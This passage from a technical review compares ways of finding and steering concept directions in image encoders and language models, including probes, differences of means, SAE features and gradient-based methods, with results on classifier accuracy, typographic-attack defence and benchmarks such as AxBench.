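| Colour, photographs | Probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| | Probe with PCA | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| | Average | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Coloured shape, drawings | Probe | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| | Probe with PCA | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| | Average | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |
| Shape, photographs | Probe | 0.3% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
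| | Probe with PCA | 9.3% | 22% | 0.9% |
| | Average | 19.7% | 1.1% | 25.8% |

Averaging worked best in every test with Qwen and Gemma, and probes with PCA worked best in every test with InternVL. The colour directions worked on photographs with varied shades and lighting, even though each came from drawings in a single shade. Shapes transferred poorly overall, but the results varied widely with the original shape. With Qwen, 86% of swaps succeeded when the original object was a star, but only 1% when it was a square.

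Savietto and colleagues attribute the probes' failure to shortcuts, in which a probe learns a direction that can separate its training images but has little influence on the language model. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the probes learned from drawings with many objects, while each average came from drawings of a single object in different positions.

The swap also moves representations by different amounts for different methods. The length of the change is |v_A·h| times the distance between v_A and v_B. If a red object has a reading of 8 along one method's direction for "red" and 1 along another's, and the distances are equal, the first method moves the representation eight times as far. A probe's direction has to separate red from non-red objects cleanly, but the readings along it can be small. Some of the probes may therefore have failed because the swap moved the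 representations too little.

The probe's design also affects how well steering works. The main probes learn a single vector that both weights the patches and detects the concept. When Savietto and colleagues instead trained probes on the plain average of all patch vectors, success with drawn shapes rose from 0% to 53.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 10.4% for Gemma.

### Using the language model to find the direction

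*Decoder-as-a-Probe* uses the same step length for every method. It edits the vectors that enter the language model of Qwen3-VL-4B, but only those covering the chosen object. At a strength of 1, the step is as long as the object's average vector. Steering succeeds if Qwen3-VL-4B answers with the target concept, so here too the evaluation relies on the steered model's own output.

The table gives success rates at that strength. "Difference of means" is the average vector for the target concept minus the average for the original one. The probe is a ridge regression, and the researchers chose its penalty based on accuracy on validation images. DaP is the study's own method.

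| Direction | Images per concept | Colour | Material | Shape | Activity | Object name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 16 | 19.8% | 27.0% | 21.8% | 14.9% | 21.3% |
| Difference of means | 256 | 39.8% | 42.3% | 35.0% | 31.7% | 28.0% |
| Probe | 16 | 26.0% | 22.5% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 9.7% |
| Probe | 256 | 57.0% | 50.7% | 42.8% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
| DaP | 1 | 75.2% | 76.5% | 82.0% | 57.2% | 27.5% |
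| DaP | 16 | 83.5% | 82.2% | 86.3% | 80.3% | 43.8% |

With 256 images per concept, probes beat the difference of means for colours, materials, shapes and activities, but did much worse for object names. With 16 images, neither was consistently better. Most of these rates are based on 400 objects, and those for activities on 208, so differences of a few points mean little.

DaP does so well because it looks for the direction that most changes the language model's answer. Suppose a small change Δ in the object's average vector changes the language model's final hidden vector by JΔ, where J is a matrix of derivatives. The model scores each possible answer t by the dot product of that hidden vector with an answer vector u_t. The target's lead over the original answer then changes by

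(u_target − u_source)·JΔ = δ_DaP·Δ, where δ_DaP = Jᵀ(u_target − u_source)

For a step of fixed length, this is largest when Δ points along δ_DaP. Kim and colleagues used the same kind of derivative to test whether a classifier is sensitive to a concept direction they already had, whereas DaP uses it to find the direction.

This makes DaP good at changing one chatbot's answers, but its success is weak evidence about how the image encoder represents the concept. Still, its effect isn't limited to the question used to find the direction. With questions in Chinese about the steered images, DaP with 16 images succeeded in 83% to 94% of cases for the four attribute types, though its success with object names fell from 43.8% to 11.7%. DaP can also steer toward concepts that weren't among its training examples, because the language model has an answer vector for every word. For these concepts, it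 succeeded in 25% to 42% of cases across the four attribute types.

Some examples suggest that the edit changes more than a single answer. In one, the researchers steered the representation of a moving taxi toward "parked" but left the motion blur, and the chatbot invented another cause for the blur. They picked this example from results that varied with the wording of the question.

DaP's advantage looks smaller when side effects are compared at equal success rates. For the four attribute types, with every method at a 40% success rate, DaP changed 4.3% of answers about unrelated attributes, compared with 5.9% for the probe and 9.5% for the difference of means. It changed the object's name in 8.7% of cases, compared with 10.9% for the probe and 23.1% for the difference of means. DaP had 16 images per concept and the other two methods had 256, so its main advantage over a well-trained probe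 may be that it needs fewer labels.

### Why do probes work in one study and fail in the other?

Savietto and colleagues found that probes mostly failed while averages worked, but in *Decoder-as-a-Probe* probes did slightly better for most attributes. One likely reason is that *Decoder-as-a-Probe* moves vectors the same distance with every method, so a probe can't fail just because its readings are small. Its probes also learned from photographs of the kind used in the test, and from vectors averaged over a single object.

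The penalty on the probe's weights may matter too. As explained earlier, a strong penalty turns a ridge probe's direction toward the difference of means. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* chose a penalty for Qwen3-VL-4B and reused it for the other chatbots. In two of these, Idefics3 and Ministral 3, the two methods' success rates for the four attribute types were within 2.5 points of each other with 256 images per concept. If the vectors in these chatbots vary less than those in Qwen3-VL-4B, the same penalty is effectively stronger, which could explain the similar results.

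How well a probe steers depends on its training images, its penalty and the length of the step. Neither study varies these one at a time, so their disagreement is not evidence that either method is better in general.

### What can be compared, and what is missing?

Kravets and colleagues use SAE features learned from text to remove an object or replace it with another. They edit inside the language model, later than the other studies do. Edits confined to the object's patches worked much more often with DINOv2 than with CLIP, but this compares encoders rather than ways of finding a direction.

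| Study | Where the edit happens | Judge | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues | Layer 11 of CLIP | CLIP's text encoder | SAE features and neurons |
| Pach and colleagues | Layer 22 of CLIP | GPT-4.1-mini, reading LLaVA's answers | SAE features and difference of means |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Layer 22 of CLIP, in the main tests | A text model, reading LLaVA's answers | Original and modified SAEs |
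| Savietto and colleagues | All image vectors entering the language model | The steered chatbot's answers | Probes and averages |
| *Decoder-as-a-Probe* | One object's vectors entering the language model | The steered chatbot's answers | Probes, difference of means and DaP |
| Kravets and colleagues | Inside the language model | The steered chatbot's descriptions | Image encoders |

Results can be compared only within a study, because the studies set different tasks. SAE features reached 48.7% in Pach and colleagues' test, in which LLaVA had to mention a concept while writing about something else. Averages reached 84.7% in Savietto and colleagues' colour test, in which a chatbot had to answer a direct question about a colour.

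Most of these tests also measure the image encoder and the language model together. If the answer doesn't change, the direction may be wrong, or a successful change to the representation may have had no effect on the language model. Joseph and colleagues avoid this problem by evaluating CLIP's own output, but they don't compare SAE features with probes or differences of means.

None of these studies compares a trained probe, a difference of means and an SAE feature for adding the same concept to the same encoder's summary vector. A direct comparison should use the same training images for every method, and concepts that people chose and labelled without looking at the SAE. As described earlier, it should also compare the methods at equal success rates, use a separately trained judge, measure accuracy on unrelated labels, and include random directions as a control.

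## Can steering make a classifier more accurate?

Steering can make a classifier more accurate, but the gains are mostly small unless the classifier relies heavily on a misleading cue. Removing a cue helps only if it is misleading; in SwordBench, removing a concept often lowered accuracy on images that never had it. Another approach is to strengthen whatever the encoder has already detected in the image. This needs no labels and raised CLIP's zero-shot accuracy by about 0.5 to 4 points in tests on nine datasets.

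### Suppressing a misleading cue

Joseph and colleagues tried to correct two of CLIP's biases by suppressing SAE features. On CelebA, CLIP classified people as men or women, and the misleading cue was blond hair. On Waterbirds, it classified birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and the misleading cue was the background.

They chose features whose average activation was higher by more than a set threshold when the cue was present. They set these features to zero, one layer at a time, and tried thresholds from 0.000001 to 1 on validation images. Under a strict rule, they picked the threshold that did best on both overall and worst-group accuracy. Under a relaxed rule, they prioritized the worst group and allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%. As a control, they ran the same search on CLIP's own neurons.

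| Dataset | Rule | Best layer for SAE | Overall, SAE | Worst group, SAE | Best worst group, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | No steering | – | 92.78% | 77.78% | 77.78% |
| CelebA | Strict | 7 | 93.61% | 81.11% | 78.89% |
| CelebA | Relaxed | 9 | 94.72% | 86.67% | 80.56% |
| Waterbirds | No steering | – | 68.81% | 22.43% | 22.43% |
| Waterbirds | Strict | 2 | 68.99% | 24.61% | 22.43% |
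| Waterbirds | Relaxed | 5 | 70.07% | 36.60% | 22.43% |

The CelebA percentages are consistent with a test set of 720 images, 180 in each of the four groups. If that is right, the strict rule corrected a net six of the 40 mistakes in the worst group, and the relaxed rule corrected 16. The relaxed rule classified 14 more images correctly overall, so the other three groups lost a net two correct answers between them.

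These numbers are small, but the effect on CelebA is probably real. Under the strict rule, worst-group accuracy rose in 40 of the 58 combinations of layer and SAE and fell in none. Zeroing random features left it at 77.78% every time. The best figures are less reliable because they are the highest of 58 results, apparently selected on the test images. Someone who had to choose the layer and SAE in advance should expect a smaller gain.

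The Waterbirds gains are weaker. The strict rule improved worst-group accuracy in only five of 36 combinations, and the best of these gained 14 correct images out of 642. The relaxed rule gained 91, but the resulting 36.6% accuracy is still below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. The main results also pair the 24.61% worst-group accuracy at layer 2 with an overall accuracy of 71.95% from a different SAE, with which worst-group accuracy fell to 21.65%.

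SAE features clearly outperformed neurons here, though neurons achieved part of the gain on CelebA under the relaxed rule. A stronger baseline would be projecting out a difference-of-means or probe direction for "blond", which needs the same labels but no SAE.

The best layers were earlier for Waterbirds than for CelebA under both rules. Joseph and colleagues suggest that a diffuse cue, such as a background, is easiest to separate early, before it mixes with other features, while a localised cue, such as hair colour, is easiest to separate later. This is a guess, since it rests on one dataset of each kind.

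### Words written across a picture

Suppression helped more against typographic attacks, in which a word written on a photograph misleads CLIP. In CLIP's last layer, Joseph and colleagues zeroed the 495 text-related features described earlier, then tested the result on three benchmarks. They compared it with Defense-Prefix, a method by Azuma and Matsui that inserts a trained token before each class name. The two methods can be used together because Defense-Prefix changes only the text side and suppression only the image side.

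| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| SAE suppression | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

SAE suppression alone beats Defense-Prefix on one benchmark, by one point. Combining them works at least as well as either method alone on every benchmark, but is clearly better only on the third.

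Suppression also lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 0.7 points. If accuracy on ordinary photographs falls by the same amount, and accuracy on photographs with misleading text rises by 4 to 25 points, as in the table, then suppression raises average accuracy only when enough photographs contain misleading text. The threshold is about 3% of photographs for a 25-point gain and 15% for a 4-point gain. Suppression is therefore worth using when attacks are expected, but not for sorting holiday pictures.

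### Training a network to ignore a concept direction

A concept direction can also guide a permanent correction of the network. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers for ten epochs with an extra penalty on

(∇g(h)·v)²

where v is the direction of the misleading cue and g is the part of the network after the chosen layer. The penalty is large when a small step along v would change the output. For a linear classifier, the gradient for class k is just its weight vector w_k, so a strong penalty pushes w_k to be orthogonal to v. Projecting v out of the representations has the same effect on the score, because

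w_k·(h − (v·h)v) = (w_k − (w_k·v)v)·h

Fine-tuning can also adjust the other weights to make up for what the classifier loses, which run-time steering can't do.

The ResNet-18 results described earlier were mixed, but on the other two networks the difference of means recovered more of the lost accuracy in all four tests. Each table cell gives accuracy on clean images, then accuracy when every test image has the cue.

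| Network and cue | No correction | SVM direction | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, timestamp | 82%, 28% | 81%, 36% | 80%, 69% |
| VGG16, brightness | 78%, 50% | 69%, 70% | 78%, 75% |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 87%, 55% | 87%, 54% | 86%, 61% |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 79%, 46% | 79%, 50% | 74%, 61% |

The standard errors are about one point, so the 41-point gain for VGG16 with timestamps is far larger than chance would explain. It is also much larger than anything in the CLIP suppression tests. But the researchers had planted the timestamps themselves, and the uncorrected network relied on them so heavily that correcting it could recover a lot of accuracy.

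Real cues in skin photographs left less room for improvement. For VGG16, the difference of means raised accuracy on images with a pasted-in ruler from 72% to 79%, compared with 74% for the SVM direction. On images with band-aids, the difference of means raised accuracy from 75% to 79% and the SVM direction raised it to 78%. Neither method changed accuracy on images with skin markers. Band-aids had lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy by only about five points, and correcting the network with the difference of means lowered accuracy from 82% to 79% on images with band-aids and from 87% to 84% on clean ones. It is worth measuring how much a suspected shortcut lowers accuracy before correcting a network for it.

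### Separating correlated directions

Steering can make a classifier less accurate if the direction includes other concepts. In the experiment by Erogullari and colleagues described earlier, a network had to recognise blond hair, and 40% of the blond training photographs but only 0.5% of the others had a timestamp. About 15% of CelebA faces are blond. By the same arithmetic as for mustaches, about 93% of the photographs with a timestamp show blond people, compared with about 10% of the rest. The difference of means for "timestamp" should therefore include over 80% of the vector for "blond", the concept the network has to detect. This probably explains much of the lost accuracy on clean photographs.

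The penalty that Erogullari and colleagues use to separate the directions is

α Σ (βᵢⱼ vᵢ·vⱼ)²

The sum runs over pairs of concept directions, each scaled to length 1. The weight βᵢⱼ is normally 1, and the user can raise it for pairs that need more separation. The timestamp experiment used a weight of 100 for its chosen pairs, which multiplies their squared cosines by 10,000. In one sweep over α, values between 0.0001 and 1 made the directions fully orthogonal, and detection was on average at least as good as before.

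The same separation also helped when adding a concept. Adding the ordinary "necktie" direction in an image generator also gave some faces a mustache or eyeglasses, while the separated direction added a necktie with fewer side effects. The researchers show this with example pictures but don't measure it.

The penalty can only separate concepts that someone has labelled. In the timestamp experiment, these were CelebA's 40 attributes, the timestamp and the white box. If the timestamp had also tended to appear with an unlabelled property, such as a particular camera, the timestamp direction could still have included a component for that property.

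### Strengthening what is already there

Chatzoudis and colleagues' Visual Sparse Steering doesn't require knowing what is misleading the classifier. It multiplies an image's active SAE features by γ, adds λ times the decoded change to CLIP's summary vector h, and rescales the result to h's original length. For the smaller CLIP model, each image activates 64 of the SAE's 3,072 features.

On CIFAR-100, the best settings were γ = 1.5 and λ = 2.1. As shown earlier, a perfect SAE would give h + α(h − b) before rescaling, where α = λ(γ − 1) and b is close to the average representation. Here α is 1.05, so the step would roughly double the image's distance from the average.

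To see why this could change a label, take a class with text vector t_k. Its score becomes

t_k·(h + α(h − b)) = (1 + α) (t_k·h − (α/(1 + α)) t_k·b)

The factor 1 + α is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class scores highest. The ranking depends on the original score minus a constant for each class, which is larger for classes whose text resembles the average image. This lowers the relative scores of classes to which CLIP tends to give high scores whatever the picture shows.

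As an invented example, suppose a photograph of a tractor scores 0.26 for "lawn mower" and 0.25 for "tractor", while the average image scores 0.24 for "lawn mower" and 0.20 for "tractor". With α = 1, the method subtracts half of the average image's score from each, which puts "tractor" ahead by 0.15 to 0.14. On CIFAR-100's tractor images, accuracy rose from 55% to 80%, and CLIP's most common wrong answer had been "lawn mower".

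Someone could subtract these constants from the class scores without training an SAE. This would only approximate the SAE method, because CLIP normalises and projects the summary vector before comparing it with text. It is still the obvious baseline, but the main results don't include it. They show that the method works, but not whether the sparse features contribute anything beyond the average.

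### When amplification hurts

Visual Sparse Steering improved accuracy on all nine datasets when the SAE was trained on unlabelled images from the same dataset. It sometimes lowered accuracy substantially when a single SAE was trained on the first three datasets together. The table gives zero-shot accuracy for the smaller CLIP model. The last column shows results with a reliability check added, along with the share of images that the check allowed to be steered.

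| Dataset | No steering | Own SAE | Shared SAE | Shared SAE with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.07% | 64.52% | 64.63% | 64.63% (100%) |
| CUB-200, bird species | 51.76% | 52.69% | 48.81% | 51.79% (0.6%) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.64% | 58.14% | 59.73% | 58.65% (99%) |
| Aircraft | 24.87% | 27.69% | 18.57% | 24.87% (0.1%) |
| Food | 80.72% | 81.20% | 81.06% | 80.70% (0.9%) |
| Flowers | 63.70% | 64.81% | 64.11% | 64.34% (23%) |
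| Caltech-101 | 78.53% | 80.95% | 79.72% | 78.76% (24%) |
| SUN, scenes | 51.79% | 54.80% | 45.78% | 51.92% (7%) |
| EuroSAT, satellite images | 31.61% | 34.65% | 30.76% | 31.57% (86%) |

The check divides the SAE's squared reconstruction error on an image by the squared distance between that image's vector and the average vector. A ratio above 1 means the average vector would have been closer to the image's vector than the SAE's reconstruction was. With the shared SAE, the ratio was about 0.21 on CIFAR-100, 0.44 on Tiny-ImageNet and 1.93 on CUB-200. At 1.93, the error in the steering step is larger than the intended change. Chatzoudis and colleagues leave an image unsteered if its ratio exceeds the 99th percentile for training images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Setting this cutoff requires no labels.

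The check prevents the large losses on aircraft, scenes and birds, mostly by switching steering off, but it also removes most of the gain on Caltech-101. On EuroSAT, steering only the 54% of images that passed a stricter cutoff gave 30.39% accuracy, lower than steering all of them or none. A good reconstruction means the steering step is faithful to the image, but the amplified features may still be irrelevant to the label.

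On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy fell from 59.73% to 58.64% with a looser cutoff that still steered 99.34% of the images. Leaving the other 0.66% unsteered can change accuracy by at most 0.66 points, but the drop was 1.09 points, so the runs with and without the check must have differed in some other way.

Better prompts can help more than steering. On Tiny-ImageNet, an ensemble of prompts raised accuracy to 61.39%, three times the gain from Visual Sparse Steering with the dataset's own SAE. Using both gave 62.79%, so the benefits partly add up. C-TPT reached 63.20%, but it has to run an optimisation to tune the prompt for each test image.

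### Borrowing evidence from similar images

Chatzoudis and colleagues suspect that amplifying every active feature misses much of the possible gain in accuracy, because features that matter for reconstruction may not matter for the label. To estimate how much better a selective method could do, they used DINOv2 to find the 50 training images most similar to each test image. They labelled these neighbours with CLIP, took the average SAE code of those with the most common label, subtracted the average code of the rest, and steered along the difference. They also tried the same subtraction on CLIP's vectors, without an SAE.

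| Method | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 61.1% | 51.8% | 56.6% |
| Amplify all active features | 64.5% | 52.7% | 58.1% |
| Neighbours, in the SAE code | 77.1% | 52.8% | 72.1% |
| Neighbours, without an SAE | 77.2% | 47.9% | 74.1% |

Steering raises accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet by about 16 points without human labels. Most of this gain seems to come from the neighbours, since DINOv2 adds information about which images belong together, and the version without an SAE does slightly better on both datasets. The similar results with and without an SAE fit the earlier algebra, which showed that a difference of means in the SAE's code gives nearly the same direction as an ordinary difference of means. The SAE did help on CUB-200, where steering without it lowered accuracy.

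With the neighbours' true labels, accuracy in the SAE code rose to 82.0%, 58.8% and 73.3%. Chatzoudis and colleagues interpret the gap to these figures as how much better feature selection could still improve accuracy. But the test also uses a second encoder and correct labels, so it can't show how much better feature selection alone would help.

### Steering or training a new classifier?

Anyone with class labels can train a new linear classifier on the frozen representations. Radford and colleagues found that on most datasets this beat zero-shot classification by 10 to 25 points, far more than the 0.5 to 4 points gained with Visual Sparse Steering. The comparison is rough because the datasets and CLIP models differ, but it suggests amplification is mainly useful when there are no labels.

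The case is less clear for a misleading cue, because a new classifier may learn the same shortcut. Joseph and colleagues used labels for both the class and the cue in their suppression tests. A researcher could use the same labels to train a final classifier on equal numbers of images from each combination of class and cue, so that the cue no longer predicts the class, but they don't report that comparison. Suppression still has a practical advantage, because CLIP can accept new class names afterwards.

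### Conditioning the encoder on text

If the user can describe in words what matters in an image, the encoder can use that description. *TEVI* (Mahajan, Rao and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network that uses a caption to set how much of each SAE feature to keep in CLIP's image vector. The first test used computer-altered handwritten digits and an SAE whose 26 features each stood for a known property. Zeroing the three features for stroke thickness reduced accuracy on thickness to nearly chance and barely changed accuracy on the other five attributes. On natural photographs, the trained network improved the matching of images and captions. Classification is a different task, because the correct caption is what the classifier has to find.

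Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Visual Representations*, instead let the text influence the encoder while it processes the image. Their system, SteerViT, adds layers to a frozen DINOv2 that feed information from a written prompt into the patch vectors. Only the added parts, which have 21 million parameters, are trained. Their training task is to predict which patches a phrase refers to, using 2.28 million pairs of images and phrases.

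Steering greatly changes what the summary vector represents. In one test, the researchers inserted small objects into scenes, such as a fruit bowl in a kitchen, and searched for other pictures of the same scene with the same object. The top result was correct 43.7% of the time with DINOv2 and 96.0% with SteerViT. SteerViT's score fell by 48 points when the prompt named the wrong object, so the text does control the result.

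Steering with a general prompt such as "dog" slightly reduced accuracy in ordinary classification. Ruthardt and colleagues trained linear classifiers on three collections, of dog breeds, car models and the Waterbirds photographs, and average accuracy fell from 89.0% to 87.7%. A variant that added the text only after the last layer reached 91.8%. Users can also reduce the text's influence. At 60% strength, a score that averages classification and segmentation was slightly higher than the original DINOv2's.

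How much steering helps depends heavily on how specific the prompt is. In a test of recognising one particular object, such as your own mug among other mugs, DINOv2 scored 29.6% on a measure that combines precision and recall. SteerViT scored 27.9% with a general prompt such as "mug" and 58.1% with a detailed description of the object. Versions of DINOv2 that other researchers had fine-tuned separately for each object scored 48.0%.

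## Does the direction that detects a concept best also steer it best?

The direction that detects a concept best is usually not the one that steers it best, at least in language models, where researchers have tested the question most. For example, the direction that separates smiling faces from unsmiling ones may differ from the direction in which a face's vector moves when the person smiles. Trained probes are often among the best detectors but among the worst steering directions. The difference of means generally steers better, even where it detects the concept less well.

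### Why a good detector can steer badly

A detector can rely on anything that tends to accompany the concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports an SAE feature in a language model that distinguishes ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82. The feature responds mainly to punctuation, and in that data set ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a full stop. Steering along it would presumably change the punctuation but not the style.

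A detector can also give zero weight to a coordinate that the concept changes, if that coordinate adds no evidence beyond the others. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the cosine between the ideal classifier's weights and the difference of means is 0.78, so a step along the weights moves a vector only 78% as far along the difference of means as a step of the same length directly along it. With thousands of coordinates, the cosine can be much lower.

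Even a direction that captures the whole concept has no effect if later layers don't use it. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained a probe that was over 93% accurate at every layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, yet steering in the early layers did nothing. A better predictor was whether the model's output layer, applied directly to a middle layer's vectors, already produced the right word. Across 24 concepts, the rank correlation between this measure and the steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of that correlation comes from concepts for which both values are near zero. Without those concepts, the correlation was about 0.5 in two models but still at least 0.84 in the other three.

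Some properties may be detectable but impossible to steer with any simple direction. For example, detecting that a model's answer will be wrong doesn't necessarily provide the right answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways to steer a model toward correct answers, including with a probe's weights and with a difference of means. None consistently improved the model's success on new questions, although the tests were small.

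### From a probe to the difference of means

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the question most directly, by changing the direction in small steps. They used the same formula as for ridge regression:

(Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

As before, raising λ moves the direction from the classifier's weights toward the difference of means δ. The experiments covered 13 values of λ, and δ itself, on truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. For a fair comparison, each direction's effect was measured at the strength where it changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by a fixed amount.

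Detection was best when λ was close to the average variance within the groups, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering was best when λ was 10 to 316 times that variance. For truthfulness, the direction that detected it best had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means.

Sentiment was a partial exception. The best detector steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better. When Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for detection and steering, this gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. The main pattern held across layers. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference of means as the best detectors were.

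If images behave the same way, choosing a probe's penalty by its detection accuracy, as *Decoder-as-a-Probe* did, gives a weaker steering direction than a larger penalty would.

### What did AxBench find?

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many more methods, using 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma-2 models. Each concept had 72 training texts that expressed it and 72 that didn't. The detection test included hard cases, in which a related word appears in a different sense.

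For the steering test, the models answered ten instructions per concept at 14 steering strengths. Wu and colleagues used half the instructions to choose the best strength and scored the answers to the other half. A language model gave each answer separate ratings from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer with a 0 on any rating scores 0 overall.

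| Method | Detection AUC | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, two lightweight versions | – | 0.741 and 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
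| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The difference of means and the probe detect concepts equally well, but the difference of means has more than twice the steering score. Across the eight methods that steer by adding a direction, the rank correlation between detection and steering scores is only 0.29. The cleanest comparison is between the two SAE rows, which differ only in the choice of feature. Choosing features by how well they detected the concept raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 and slightly lowered the steering score.

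Training a vector to steer doesn't guarantee that it steers well either, since the vector trained only to steer came last. It was also the only learned direction that Wu and colleagues didn't scale to length 1, so poorly chosen strengths may partly explain its result. Prompting and fine-tuning beat every steering direction.

SAE features weren't competitive on either test, but that result is harder to interpret because the concepts were automatically generated descriptions of the SAE's own features. This helps the SAE, because every concept has a corresponding feature, but hurts it whenever a description is wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions explain at least part of the result.

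### Do SAEs help with detection?

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes improve detection, but not steering, using 113 data sets with yes-or-no labels. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two groups. For each data set, they picked the best of five ordinary classifiers on validation data, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the candidates improved the result on test data.

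With plenty of data, adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average AUC. They didn't improve the average when training examples were scarce or one class was rare, and they didn't beat ordinary logistic regression when some labels were wrong. Overall, SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of the data sets. A version that combined features from every word won 19.6% of the time, but this fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes had a comparable way to combine words.

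SAE probes also often generalized worse to new kinds of text. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French. Olson and colleagues found a similar weakness with images.

These results don't settle how well SAE features steer. In AxBench, the features chosen by label were much worse than the linear probe at detecting concepts but better at steering.

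### Choosing directions by their effect on the output

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that earlier studies chose the wrong features. Some features mainly respond to the input, others mainly change the output, and few do both. To find features that change the output, the researchers amplify a feature while the model continues the phrase "In my experience," and measure how much more probable the feature's associated words become.

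For example, one feature responds strongly to the word "primary" but has almost no effect on the output by this measure. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school". Steering with a "hair" feature that had a large effect produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

Arad and colleagues reran AxBench's steering test on the larger Gemma model and discarded features with little effect on the output. The average score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, a factor of 1.9, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, a factor of 1.2. The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to the original AxBench scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Discarding a feature also removes its concept from the test, so the higher averages cover concepts that are easier to steer, while the other methods' scores cover all the concepts.

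Two later studies also try to choose SAE features more carefully. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour aren't the best set for steering, and that features similar to a probe's direction often steer about as well. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) used the closeness of a feature's decoder vector to others to predict how strongly the feature needs to be pushed. The rank correlation was at most 0.55 in absolute value, and it weakened in deep layers.

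Researchers can also compute the direction from the output. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compared differences of means with averaged gradients, which describe how small changes to a hidden vector affect the probability of a chosen word. Across 15 tasks and ten language models, the difference of means was the best detector, but the averaged gradients steered about twice as well when the researchers also selected the layer. SAE features had the weakest average steering effect. The test somewhat favours gradients because, like them, it measures only the probability of the next word.

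### Combining or comparing SAEs with the difference of means

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use an SAE to clean up other directions. They select the features that best distinguish the two groups, multiply their activations by m, decode the result, and add back the reconstruction error. They then compute a probe or a difference of means from the new vectors. For the difference of means, this gives

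δ + (m − 1) Σⱼ (z̄₁ⱼ − z̄₀ⱼ)dⱼ

where the sum covers the selected features, z̄₁ⱼ and z̄₀ⱼ are a feature's averages with and without the concept, and dⱼ is its decoder vector. With m between 10 and 100, the selected features can dominate the direction.

On six concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate rose from 10% to 19% for probes and from 19% to 26% for the difference of means. Each concept had only 50 test prompts, so a six-point gain on one concept is a difference of three answers. The method also has up to 35 combinations of settings that the ordinary directions lack, so some of the gain may be luck.

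*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) compared single SAE features with the difference of means in Gemma-2 models. The table shows success rates on two maths problem sets (GSM8K and SVAMP) and three formatting tasks.

| Task | Model size | Difference of means | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2 billion | 13.0% | 18.9% |
| GSM8K | 9 billion | 58.7% | 52.2% |
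| SVAMP | 9 billion | 56.0% | 70.8% |
| JSON format | 9 billion | 97.6% | 43.9% |
| Lowercase | 9 billion | 95.6% | 92.2% |
| Uppercase | 9 billion | 65.5% | 81.6% |

Neither method is consistently better. The maths scores count an answer as correct if the right number appears anywhere in it, even if the final answer is wrong. Adding a single word to the prompt often worked about as well as the SAE feature. For example, the smaller model reached 18.4% on GSM8K with "Since" added.

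### Which findings carry over to images?

The geometry should also apply to images, because the difference between a filter and a pattern doesn't depend on text. There is evidence of the same gap between detection and steering in images. The linear SVM detected watermarks almost perfectly, but projecting out its direction left most of the mistakes the watermarks caused. Zaigrajew and colleagues also conclude that standard classification scores are poor substitutes for measuring overlap between concepts or collateral damage. But the ranking of methods depends on the goal, since on faces the SVM did far less damage than the difference of means.

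Checking whether a direction matters is easier when a classifier uses the image's summary vector directly. If the classifier is linear, with weight vector w_k for class k, adding a direction v can't change any label when w_k·v is the same for every class, even if v detects the concept perfectly. Billa's finding is more relevant to edits in a middle layer, or to edits of patch vectors that a chatbot's language model processes further.

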